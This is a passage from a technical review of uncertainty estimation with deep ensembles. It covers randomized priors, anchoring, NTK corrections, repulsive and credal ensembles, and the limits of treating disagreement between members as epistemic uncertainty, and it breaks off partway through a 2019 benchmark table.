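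*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. If the program has never received a reward, every member of the ensemble may learn to predict zero for every action. Bootstrap samples do not help, because their rewards are all zero too. Without disagreement between members, nothing leads the program to try new actions.

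Their method gives each member its own noise in the data and its own draw from the prior. Consider a model with one weight, in which $y_i$ equals $w x_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a Gaussian prior for $w$ with mean $\bar w$ and variance $\lambda$. The posterior is Gaussian with variance $v$ and mean $\mu$:

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu = v\left(\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\bar w}{\lambda}\right)$$

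Training one member takes three steps:

1. Replace each outcome $y_i$ with a draw $\tilde y_i$ from a Gaussian with mean $y_i$ and variance $\sigma^2$.
2. Draw a weight $\tilde w$ from the prior.
3. Find the weight that minimises $\sum_i (\tilde y_i - w x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}(w - \tilde w)^2$.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the trained weight

$$\hat w = v\left(\frac{\sum_i x_i \tilde y_i}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\tilde w}{\lambda}\right)$$

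This is the formula for the posterior mean, with random draws in place of $y_i$ and $\bar w$. Since those draws have means $y_i$ and $\bar w$, the mean of $\hat w$ is $\mu$. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w) = v^2\left(\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) = v^2 \cdot \frac{1}{v} = v$$

Each member is therefore an exact, independent sample from the posterior. The same argument works for linear models with many weights if matrices replace the sums. Both kinds of randomness are necessary. For example, with one observation at $x = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$, the noisy target and the prior draw each contribute 0.25 to the posterior variance of 0.5.

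Osband and colleagues also tested a version in which each member is the sum of two networks. One has fixed random weights and acts as a draw from the prior. Training adjusts the other until the sum fits the noisy data. Far from the data, the members' predictions differ partly because their fixed networks differ. The two versions are equivalent for linear models, but the two-network version did significantly better in deep reinforcement learning. Osband and colleagues suggest that a prior is easier to impose on a few outputs than on a huge number of weights. Neither version gives exact posterior samples for nonlinear networks.

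### Anchoring without noisy targets

In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues kept the prior draws but left the training outcomes unchanged. They called each draw an anchor because the penalty pulls an ensemble member towards it instead of towards zero.

In the one-weight model, the anchored members have the correct mean but too little variance. Let $r = v/\lambda$ be the fraction of the prior variance that remains after seeing the data. The posterior variance is $r\lambda$, but the anchored members' variance is only $r^2\lambda$. With $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$ and nine observations at $x = 1$, $r$ is 0.1, so their variance is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Drawing the anchors with variance $\lambda/r$ would correct this, but doing so for a network would require knowing in advance how tightly the data determine the weights.

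The variance is correct when $r$ is 1 or 0, since squaring does not change either number. A weight has $r = 1$ if the training data carry no information about it. For example, if a hidden unit is inactive on every training input, its outgoing weight affects predictions only on other inputs. If the data fix the sum of two weights exactly but do not constrain their difference, the sum has $r = 0$ and the difference has $r = 1$. Pearce and colleagues argue that networks contain enough such cases to make anchoring accurate. Their proofs assume that the likelihood is a Gaussian function of the weights. For a network, this can hold at best around a single minimum.

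Anchored ensembles had a lower NLL than the published deep ensemble results on four of the ten regression datasets from the 2017 experiments. The gains were largest on the three datasets with almost no noise, where the NLL was 0.96 against 1.38 on energy, −7.17 against −5.63 on naval propulsion, and 0.37 against 1.18 on yacht. The deep ensembles had an advantage on noisier data because they learned a separate variance for each input, while the anchored networks assumed constant noise.

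Pearce and colleagues also trained ensembles of five networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and tested them on random noise. With no penalty, the ensemble had at least 90% confidence on 4.5% of the noise images, compared with 14.3% with a penalty towards zero and 0.6% with anchors. Anchoring slightly reduced accuracy on clothing, to 88.0% from 89.0% with no penalty, while the penalty towards zero gave 87.8%.

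### A missing random function in very wide networks

The linear argument can be extended to very wide networks. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, training changes each weight so little that the output depends almost linearly on the changes. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from a known formula for such a network. If a member computes the function $f_0$ before training, then after gradient flow on squared error it computes

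$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\big(f_0(X) - Y\big)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and outcomes. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ measures how strongly a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. The formula takes the errors of $f_0$ on the training data, spreads them to $x$ according to $\Theta$, and subtracts them. The trained network fits every training outcome exactly, but members still differ elsewhere because their initial functions differed.

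In this limit $f_0$ is a draw from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $K$ gives the covariance between the values of $f_0$ at two inputs. If $K$ equaled $\Theta$, the formula would produce exact samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior covariance $\Theta$ and noise-free observations. But $\Theta$ is larger, because it equals $K$ plus a contribution from the weights before the last layer, which training also changes.

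Suppose there is one training input $a$, with outcome $y$, and one test input $b$. Before training, a member's outputs $f_0(a)$ and $f_0(b)$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Call their covariance matrix $K$. Let $\Theta$ be 2 for each input with itself and 0.7 between them. After training, the member predicts $f_0(b) - 0.35\,(f_0(a) - y)$ at $b$. Over random starts, this prediction has mean $0.35y$ and variance $1 - 0.35 + 0.12 = 0.77$. The posterior with prior covariance $\Theta$ has the same mean but a variance of 1.76, and the posterior with prior covariance $K$ has mean $0.5y$ and variance 0.75, so the distribution of plain members' predictions matches neither posterior.

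He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding a fixed random function to each member:

$$\delta(x) = \nabla_w f(x, w_0) \cdot w^*$$

Here $w_0$ denotes the member's starting weights, and $w^*$ is a second random draw of starting weights with the last layer's weights set to zero. The member predicts $f(x) + \delta(x)$, and training leaves $\delta$ unchanged. In the infinite-width limit, $\delta$ is independent of $f_0$ and has covariance $\Theta - K$, so $f_0 + \delta$ has covariance $\Theta$, as the posterior formula requires. In the example, adding $\delta$ raises the variance at $b$ from 0.77 to 1.76.

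The result requires infinite width, a particular scaling of the weights, and squared error. For noisy outcomes, He and colleagues add the noisy targets and the penalty of Osband and colleagues. They point out that Osband and colleagues' method, used alone in a wide network, has the same mismatch between $K$ and $\Theta$. The prior also comes from the architecture rather than from beliefs about the task.

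In this limit, the corrected ensemble's variance is provably never smaller than the plain ensemble's. The corrected ensemble should therefore do better where plain ensembles are overconfident. In a test on flight delays, the ensembles trained on the first 700,000 flights of 2008. The corrected ensembles were slightly worse than the plain ones on the flights that came next but better on flights later in the year, when conditions had changed more.

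On handwritten digits mixed with letters, corrected ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 units, had an error rate more than 15 percentage points lower among predictions with confidence of at least 0.6. On digits alone, their error rate was about 0.2 points higher. With a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on both CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the correction made no clear difference to error at a given confidence, possibly because the theory describes networks whose internal features hardly change during training, which is a poor description of many image classifiers.

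### Repulsion between members

Plain members train without any information about each other, so nothing stops several from learning the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin add a force that pushes them apart. At each step, member $m$ moves by

$$\Delta w_m = \eta\Bigg(\underbrace{\nabla_{w_m} \log p(w_m \mid D)}_{\text{attraction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_{w_m} k(w_m, w_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} k(w_m, w_j)}}_{\text{repulsion}}\Bigg)$$

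where $\eta$ is the step size and $k(w_m, w_j) = \exp(-\|w_m - w_j\|^2/h)$ measures how close two members are, on a distance scale set by $h$. The attraction term moves the member towards weights with higher posterior probability, as ordinary training with a penalty does. The other term moves it away from its neighbours. With one weight, $h = 1$ and two members at 0 and 1, the repulsion term for the first member is 0.54. Subtracting it moves that member in the negative direction, away from the second.

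The two terms come from minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the members, $\rho$, and the posterior. The steepest descent direction is $\nabla \log p(w \mid D) - \nabla \log \rho(w)$, which is zero everywhere once $\rho$ equals the posterior. Since $\rho$ is unknown, the method estimates it by adding up smooth bumps centred on each member's weights. D'Angelo and Fortuin's guarantee therefore applies only as the number of members goes to infinity. With a single member, the repulsion term is zero and the update just searches for a maximum of the posterior.

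Repulsion between weights can fail because two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, yet their weights may be far apart. Such networks hardly repel each other, although the second adds nothing to the ensemble. An ensemble of a few members is also far too small to estimate a density over millions of weights.

D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also apply the repulsion to outputs. Let $f_m$ be member $m$'s outputs on a batch of training inputs. The update becomes

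$$\Delta w_m = \eta \left(\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial w_m}\right)^{\!\top} \Bigg(\nabla_{f_m} \log p(f_m \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{f_m} k(f_m, f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_m, f_j)}\Bigg)$$

The expression in large brackets is the desired change in the outputs, and the matrix of derivatives in front converts it into a change in the weights. Reordered copies now count as identical, and the repulsion acts to widen any small difference between their outputs. This version needs a prior over functions, which D'Angelo and Fortuin either specify directly or estimate from the prior over weights.

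In a small regression problem with two clusters of data, repulsion between outputs gave error bars close to those of HMC in the gap between the clusters. Plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were overconfident there. On Fashion-MNIST, repulsion between outputs also helped separate clothing from handwritten digits, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.958 to between 0.969 and 0.971 when the signal was the entropy of the averaged prediction.

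The advantage did not carry over to a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Repulsion between outputs lowered accuracy from 85.6% to about 84.8% and the area under the curve for detecting house numbers from 0.843 to about 0.79. Repulsion between weights raised accuracy slightly, to at most 85.9%, but did not improve detection.

Yashima, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, found a similar pattern with ten 16-layer networks on CIFAR-100. Plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were both 82.3% accurate, but repulsion between outputs reduced accuracy to 79.0%. They suggest that the labels of such images are nearly certain, so the members have little room to disagree on training images, and pushing their outputs apart conflicts with fitting the data.

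Their alternative applies the repulsion to the values in the last hidden layer, so that members can use different features and still reach the same answer. The members share a final layer, which gives each feature the same role in every network. Accuracy rose to 82.9%, and one pass through the data took 17 seconds instead of 16. On ImageNet, accuracy stayed at 78.0%, but accuracy on corrupted images rose from 40.9% to 42.4% in a single run. These gains may come from more varied features and do not show that the ensemble is closer to the full posterior.

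### Sampling around each member's solution

Each member of a plain ensemble uses one setting of the weights and leaves out nearby settings that fit almost as well. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, start a Markov chain at each trained member's weights and average the predictions of its samples. Long enough chains would give the Bayesian average, but a chain that stays near its starting point corrects only the average within that region. The ensemble still weights each region by how often training reaches it, as in Theorem 1 of Wild and colleagues.

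Kobialka and colleagues argue that extra hidden units make the posterior less fragmented. They illustrate this with a linear network that computes $\sum_m a_m b_m x$, where $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the weights into and out of unit $m$. With one unit, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a slope of 1, but any path between them passes through a slope of zero. With two units, setting both $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$ to $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ gives a slope of 1 for every angle $\varphi$. Increasing $\varphi$ by 180° reverses the sign of every weight without changing the function or the prior probability, so a sampler can move from a set of weights to its sign-reversed copy without crossing a region of poor fit.

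In tests by Kobialka and colleagues, most of the improvement in predictions came from the first 10 to 20 chains. They take this as a sign that sampling is feasible in practice, although results would also level off if all the chains missed the same region.

One of their comparisons used the ionosphere data, a two-class problem with 351 examples. They scored predictions by log predictive density, which is the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better. One Bayesian member scored −0.154 and 8,000 plain members together scored −0.292, equivalent to typical probabilities of 86% and 75% on the correct class. The Bayesian member took about eight times as long to train as one plain member, so the plain ensemble used nearly 1,000 times as much computation.

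Accuracy differed little, at 94.4% against 91.5%. If the test set was the usual fifth of the data, that is about two more correct answers out of 71. Most of the gain therefore came from better probabilities rather than many more correct labels.

Kobialka and colleagues compared two ensembles with matched training time on the airfoil data, a regression problem with 1,503 examples. Ten Bayesian members scored 0.766, compared with 0.029 for 125 plain members. The Bayesian ensemble also had about half the root mean squared error, 0.142 compared with 0.287.

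Some of that improvement may come from longer fitting, since the plain members may have stopped too soon. In a related test on the same data with slightly smaller networks, a single network trained for 10,000 passes had a lower error than ten plain members that had stopped early (0.237 against 0.269). The comparison also counts members rather than network evaluations. Each Bayesian member supplies 1,000 weight settings, so ten of them require 10,000 evaluations per new input, compared with 125 for the plain ensemble.

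### Why the results differ between studies

Kobialka and colleagues found large gains on small tabular datasets, but other modified ensembles had no consistent advantage. These include the noisy and repulsive versions that Wild and colleagues tested on eight regression datasets. The table shows NLLs from Kobialka and colleagues and from Yashima and colleagues. Lower is better, and values are comparable only within a row.

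| Study and change | Training data | Network | Members, plain / changed | NLL, plain | NLL, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobialka and colleagues, sampling | Ionosphere, about 250 examples | 4 layers of 16 units | 8,000 / 1 | 0.292 | 0.154 |
| Same, sampling | Airfoil, about 1,050 examples | 4 layers of 16 units | 125 / 10 | −0.029 | −0.766 |
| Same, sampling | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | Residual network, 76,106 weights | 10 / 10 | 0.534 | 0.515 |
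| Yashima and colleagues, repulsion between weights | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 16-layer residual network | 10 / 10 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Same, repulsion between outputs | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 16-layer residual network | 10 / 10 | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Same, repulsion between features | ImageNet, over a million images | 50-layer residual network | 5 / 5 | 0.853 | 0.859 |

The networks with 16 units per layer have around 1,000 weights, while the 50-layer network has about 25 million. With a few hundred examples, many different weight settings remain plausible around each solution, so using only one of them can make predictions much worse. Tens of thousands of images constrain the predictions more tightly. This would explain why sampling helped much less on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy only from 82.2% to 82.7% while adding about a quarter to the computing time.

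There are other differences besides dataset size. Yashima and colleagues used training settings that earlier researchers had tuned heavily for plain networks, and they applied temperature scaling before calculating the NLL. Both choices leave less overconfidence for a Bayesian method to correct. Repulsion also keeps only one weight setting per member, so its failure to help large networks is weak evidence of what sampling around each solution would do. The HMC experiment on CIFAR-10 did sample a larger network, and its predictions were more accurate than a plain ensemble's on ordinary images but less accurate on corrupted ones.

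## What disagreement between members measures and what it misses

Disagreement between members measures only how much retraining the network with another seed changes a prediction. In the usual formulas, the spread of the members' predictions is labeled "epistemic", but the arithmetic does not justify the label. The label is reasonable if retraining changes the answer mainly where the data don't determine it, and if the errors all members share are small.

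### Comparing disagreement with a bootstrap estimate

The strongest recent argument for this reading comes from Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start from a Bayesian measure, the mutual information between the answer and the network's weights, which averages over the posterior instead of over an ensemble's members. For a large training set of $n$ examples, they prove that it is approximately

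$$I \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance that the fitted probability would have over repeated training sets. If someone estimates a coin's chance of heads from $n$ tosses, the formula gives a mutual information of $1/(2n)$ nats, or 0.005 nats after 100 tosses. The same spread in the fitted probability gives a larger mutual information when the outcome is nearly certain. With two classes and a standard deviation of 0.05, the mutual information is 0.005 nats at a true probability of 0.5 and 0.026 nats at 0.95.

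The formula depends on how much predictions vary over repeated training sets, which the bootstrap estimates. Jain and Bates therefore train networks on resampled data and calculate the mutual information from the networks' predictions. They give every example a random weight instead of leaving some out, so each network trains on all the data. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian quantity approaches 1 as the training set grows.

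Each of these networks depends on both its resampled dataset $b$ and its seed $s$. If $p_{b,s}$ is its prediction, the bootstrap estimate splits exactly into two parts:

$$I_{\text{boot}} = \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{b,s}[p_{b,s}]\big) - \mathbb{E}_b\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p_{b,s}])\big]}_{\text{data part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p_{b,s}]) - \mathbb{E}_s[H(p_{b,s})]\big]}_{\text{seed part}}$$

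Suppose two networks trained on one resampled dataset give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two trained on another give 0.8 and 0.4. The averages for the two datasets are close, at 0.7 and 0.6, so the data part is 0.006 nats, while the seed part is 0.094 nats. A deep ensemble's mutual information is the seed part calculated for the original dataset alone.

Jain and Bates measured the two parts on CIFAR-10 by training 25 networks of 18 layers on the full training set and another 25 on each of 25 resampled versions, 650 networks in all. They compared the estimates across test images by fitting straight lines through the origin and calculating rank correlations, which show how similarly two measures order the images. They repeated the test with less CIFAR-10 data and on three other tasks, using groups of ten instead of 25 for ImageNet.

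| Task | Data part ÷ seed part | Ensemble's estimate ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble's estimate with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all data | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 25% of data | 0.22 | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% of data | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, reduced images | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions, 900 images | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

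The seed part was larger in every case, and the ensembles reproduced it well. A method that captured only this part would miss about 10% of the bootstrap estimate on the full CIFAR-10 data but 40% on the skin lesions. The ensemble's ranking of images was least faithful with the smallest CIFAR-10 training set, where reliable uncertainty estimates would be especially useful.

The CIFAR-10 ratio of 0.11 depends on the set-up, and it rose to 0.24 with ordinary bootstrap samples. The networks trained for only 15 passes through the data and reached 83% accuracy, so longer training might also change the ratio. An average over 25 seeds still contains some seed variation, which slightly inflates the part attributed to the data.

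### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities. It also assumes that the model is identifiable, meaning that only one setting does and enough data would reveal it.

Neural networks are not identifiable, because reordering hidden units leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling the weights into a unit that outputs $\max(0, z)$ and halving the weights out of it. Data can't be used to distinguish between weights that differ only in these ways, so the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely data determine the weights, lacks the inverse that the formula for $\sigma_k^2$ requires. A theorem about very large datasets is also hard to apply when an 18-layer network of this kind has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Jain and Bates acknowledge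 that both assumptions can look tenuous for deep networks.

The theorem is also hard to use as a justification for ensembles because, if its assumptions held and training found the best fit, every seed would lead to practically the same solution. The seed part would then be negligible relative to the data part, and an ensemble would show almost no epistemic uncertainty, as already happens in linear models. The theorem therefore applies where the data part makes up nearly all of the estimate, whereas the seed part dominates in the experiments. The experiments show that an ensemble captures most of a plausible estimate of uncertainty, but the proof does not establish that this estimate matches the Bayesian one for deep networks.

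Jain and Bates suggest that training more members may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data. More members average out errors caused by the random seed, but more data can reduce those errors too. In a regression test in *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), variation between seeds and variation between datasets both shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 500 points.

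### Errors that all members share

The main objection to reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty is that members with the same bias can agree on a wrong answer. Jiménez and colleagues base this argument on the decomposition of a prediction's expected error. For squared error at an input $x$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu_m(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mu_m(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}}$$

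where $f(x)$ is the true mean outcome and $\bar\mu(x)$ is the average prediction over all possible training sets and seeds. Better knowledge could remove both the bias and the variance, so both are epistemic. An ensemble's disagreement contains no information about the bias, and it captures only the part of the variance that comes from the seeds.

A network can be biased even if some setting of its weights would fit the true function perfectly. When data is limited, developers often prevent overfitting with techniques such as early stopping or a penalty on large weights. These techniques favour simple functions, which biases every member in the same direction.

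Shared bias also inflates the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because the variance that minimises a member's NLL includes any error in its mean:

$$\sigma_m^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu_m(x)\big)^2$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every member's mean is too low by 1. Each member then learns a variance of 1.01. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric variance is therefore 1.01 and its estimate of epistemic variance is 0, although the noise variance is only 0.01.

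Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a synthetic problem that has one input between 0 and 1:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise with standard deviation } x^2$$

Below $x = 0.4$, the curve completes more than seven oscillations and the noise is small. Above 0.4, the curve is simple and the noise grows. A good method should therefore report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

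The deep ensemble did the opposite on the left. Its networks, with four hidden layers of 100 units, smoothed over the oscillations and modeled the resulting errors as noise. The networks made similar errors, so the epistemic estimate stayed low.

With 100 training points, the ensemble's mean prediction differed from the true curve by 0.147 on average, while the variance between members was 0.007, a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 500 points, the average error fell to 0.100 and the standard deviation to about 0.06. More data made the members agree more closely, even in places where they were still wrong.

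Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much of the variance an ensemble captures on real data. They divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 training sets and trained five networks on each to predict trip duration. The variance of the predictions was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds and 0.0033 from the choice of training set. An ordinary ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a variance of 0.0083, close to the variance from the seeds but only about two thirds of the total. The variance from the choice of training set was about a third of the variance from the seeds, within the range Jain and Bates found for classifiers.

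The distortion of aleatoric uncertainty was much smaller on the taxi data. The ensemble's estimate exceeded the reference value by an average of 0.0004, on a variance of 0.122, although the gap was larger where its predictions were less accurate. The reference value came from the variance outputs of networks trained on all the trips, so it would include any bias that remained with the full dataset.

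Near the training data, a biased ensemble can still report roughly the right total uncertainty, because its variance output has absorbed the errors. That total may be enough for someone who needs only an error bar, but someone deciding where to collect more data would be misled, because the ensemble counts error from a lack of knowledge as unavoidable noise. Far from the training data, there were no errors to train the variance output on, so both the predicted noise and the disagreement between members may be too small.

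Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert judgement, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This is sensible, but the bound is not guaranteed. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 data, the ensemble's estimate was about 1.26 times the seed part, slightly more than the whole bootstrap estimate, which was 1.22 times the seed part.

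### Graph networks whose members barely disagree

Some architectures limit how much members can differ. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that make predictions about graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A graph can represent a road network or a molecule. In the type of network they tested, each layer combines a node's values with those of its neighbours.

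The experiments used ensembles of five models on eight datasets, with ten runs of each experiment. The simplest baseline ignored the input and always predicted the distribution of the training labels. The table shows the results for predicting traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. Lower is better for both scores.

| Method | NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 1.37 | 16.4 |
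| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the constant baseline, but its NLL was far worse because it was overconfident. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere, while the Gaussian process's uncertainty increased with distance from the measured points. Vieira and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to ensembles of graph networks, since the Bayesian graph network beat the constant baseline. However, the margin was only 0.05, with a spread of 0.09 between runs.

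On the other seven datasets, the ensembles beat the constant prediction but improved little on a single network. In classification, they raised the typical probability of the correct class by about 1% or less. In regression, the probability density at the true value usually rose by about 5%, and by 14% at most. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results. The gains in the earlier image studies that Vieira and colleagues used for comparison were around 20%.

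One experiment tested where the regression gains came from by combining the ensemble's mean with a variance that excludes disagreement, either that of one randomly chosen member or the average of all members' variances. On two of the three datasets, these hybrids had nearly the same negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the full ensemble, so most of the benefit came from a more accurate mean. On the third, a network of linked web pages called Chameleon, the hybrids did not match the ensemble as closely.

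Vieira and colleagues call this lack of disagreement epistemic collapse. The members had learned nearly the same function with different weights. Averaging their weights generally produced a worse network than any one of them, which would not happen if the weights were the same.

Vieira and colleagues link the collapse to the way these networks smooth predictions over a graph. They measure roughness by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between the predictions at neighbouring nodes. If every member fits the training labels exactly, the variance between members, summed over all nodes, satisfies

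$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any fit to the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are well connected to the labelled ones. For example, suppose three nodes lie in a row, with labels 0 and 1 at the ends. A prediction $z$ for the middle node has energy $z^2 + (1-z)^2$, which is at least 0.5. In this example $\lambda$ is 2, so if the members' average energy is at most 0.7, the variance at the middle node is at most $(0.7-0.5)/2 = 0.1$.

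The bound explains why smooth predictions limit disagreement, but it does not guarantee that a trained network's predictions will be smooth. It allows more disagreement when neighbouring nodes have different labels, as they often do in Chameleon, where the ensemble's gain was largest.

Members should agree when the data determine the answer, so low disagreement alone does not show a failure. The evidence for a real failure comes from the road data and from two tests in which the training and test nodes had different patterns of connection. On one of those datasets, the ensemble's $R^2$, the share of variation in the outcome that it explained, fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%, even though the larger errors left more room to improve the likelihood by predicting higher uncertainty.

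### Members trained for different data shifts

Another response is to make members differ in more than their seeds. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that differences between members trained with different seeds mainly reflect how sensitive training is to chance. They train each member under a different assumption about how far future data may differ from the training data.

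The assumption is expressed as a fraction $\delta$, the share of each batch that a member trains on, chosen by highest current loss. A member with $\delta = 0.5$ trains on only half of each batch, which prepares it for the worst case in which future data contain some kinds of training example up to $1/\delta = 2$ times as often as the training data do. With five members, $\delta$ rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 1, so they train on 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples from each batch of 128, and the last member trains in the ordinary way.

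The method, called CreDRO, also measures disagreement differently. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. All distributions within these ranges form a credal set, a set of distributions considered plausible. The epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and "dog" is the only other class, the credal measure is 0.35 nats and the mutual information is 0.06 nats. The credal measure depends only on the extremes, so one unusual member can change it considerably.

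Wang and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether uncertainty was higher for images from other datasets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, in percent, for ensembles of five. It shows the effects of the new training and the new measure separately.

| Training | Measure | House numbers | Places | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
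| Different seeds only | Mutual information | 92.4 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 87.7 |
| Different seeds only | Credal set | 93.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 88.8 |
| Different assumed shifts | Mutual information | 95.3 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 88.9 |
| Different assumed shifts | Credal set | 96.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |

Averaged over the five datasets, the new training added 1.4 points, the new measure added 1.3, and both together added 2.7. Someone who already has an ordinary ensemble can therefore get almost half the improvement by calculating its disagreement differently.

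The results give less support to the idea that varied assumptions about data shift caused the rest of the gain. When Wang and colleagues raised the lowest $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the members trained on between 115 and 128 examples from each batch, so they made nearly the same assumption. The scores stayed the same to one decimal place on four datasets and fell by 0.5 points on house numbers. If variety between members were the source of the gain, narrowing the range should have reduced it. Wang and colleagues present the result as robustness to the choice of $\delta$.

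Concentrating on difficult examples may matter more. In a test with 10% of the training labels deliberately wrong, choosing high-loss examples gave scores 2.2 to 3.5 points higher than choosing at random when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, places or CIFAR-100 photographs. In the main experiment, the new training also raised the average accuracy of individual members from 94.3% to 95.4%, which may itself help separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

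Wang and colleagues also tested CreDRO on images of lymph node tissue from hospitals whose scanners were absent from the training data. They discarded the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Averaged over all discard rates, CreDRO was more accurate than an ordinary ensemble.

Researchers rely on such tests because nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues warn that a method may do well on them for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty. CreDRO's members still share an architecture and a dataset. Giving more weight to difficult training examples can prepare them for a different mixture of those examples, but it cannot correct labels that are wrong throughout the data or add kinds of images that the data lack.

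## Comparison with other uncertainty methods and with one larger network

People make three claims about deep ensembles: that they predict better than their members, that they beat other methods with the same compute, and that they provide something no single network can. The first is close to a mathematical fact, because the NLL of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the members' average NLL. The claims about other methods and larger networks depend on experiments, and the evidence for them is weaker.

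### The 2019 benchmark

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, including Lakshminarayanan. It tested whether a model's probabilities stay trustworthy as the test data become less like the training data.

The study compared seven methods: an ordinary network, the same network after temperature scaling, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and four variants that applied either Monte Carlo dropout or variational inference to the whole network or only to its last layer.

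Some of their changes to the test data left the correct answers unchanged. They rotated and shifted MNIST digits, and they applied 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. In a click-prediction dataset of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values. In other tests, none of the available answers was correct. For instance, networks trained on ten newsgroup topics had to classify posts about ten other topics, and networks trained on ten classes of bacterial DNA had to classify DNA from sixty other classes.

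The table summarises the results for all 80 combinations of corruption and severity. The upper quartile of the calibration error is the value that a quarter of these combinations exceeded. Lower values are better for all the metrics, and the Brier scores are sums over the classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median Brier | CIFAR-10: median calibration error | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median Brier | ImageNet: median calibration error | ImageNet: upper quartile |
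|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 12.7% | 28.8% | 0.733 | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 4.9% | 18.0% | 0.726 | 7.2% | 12.9% |
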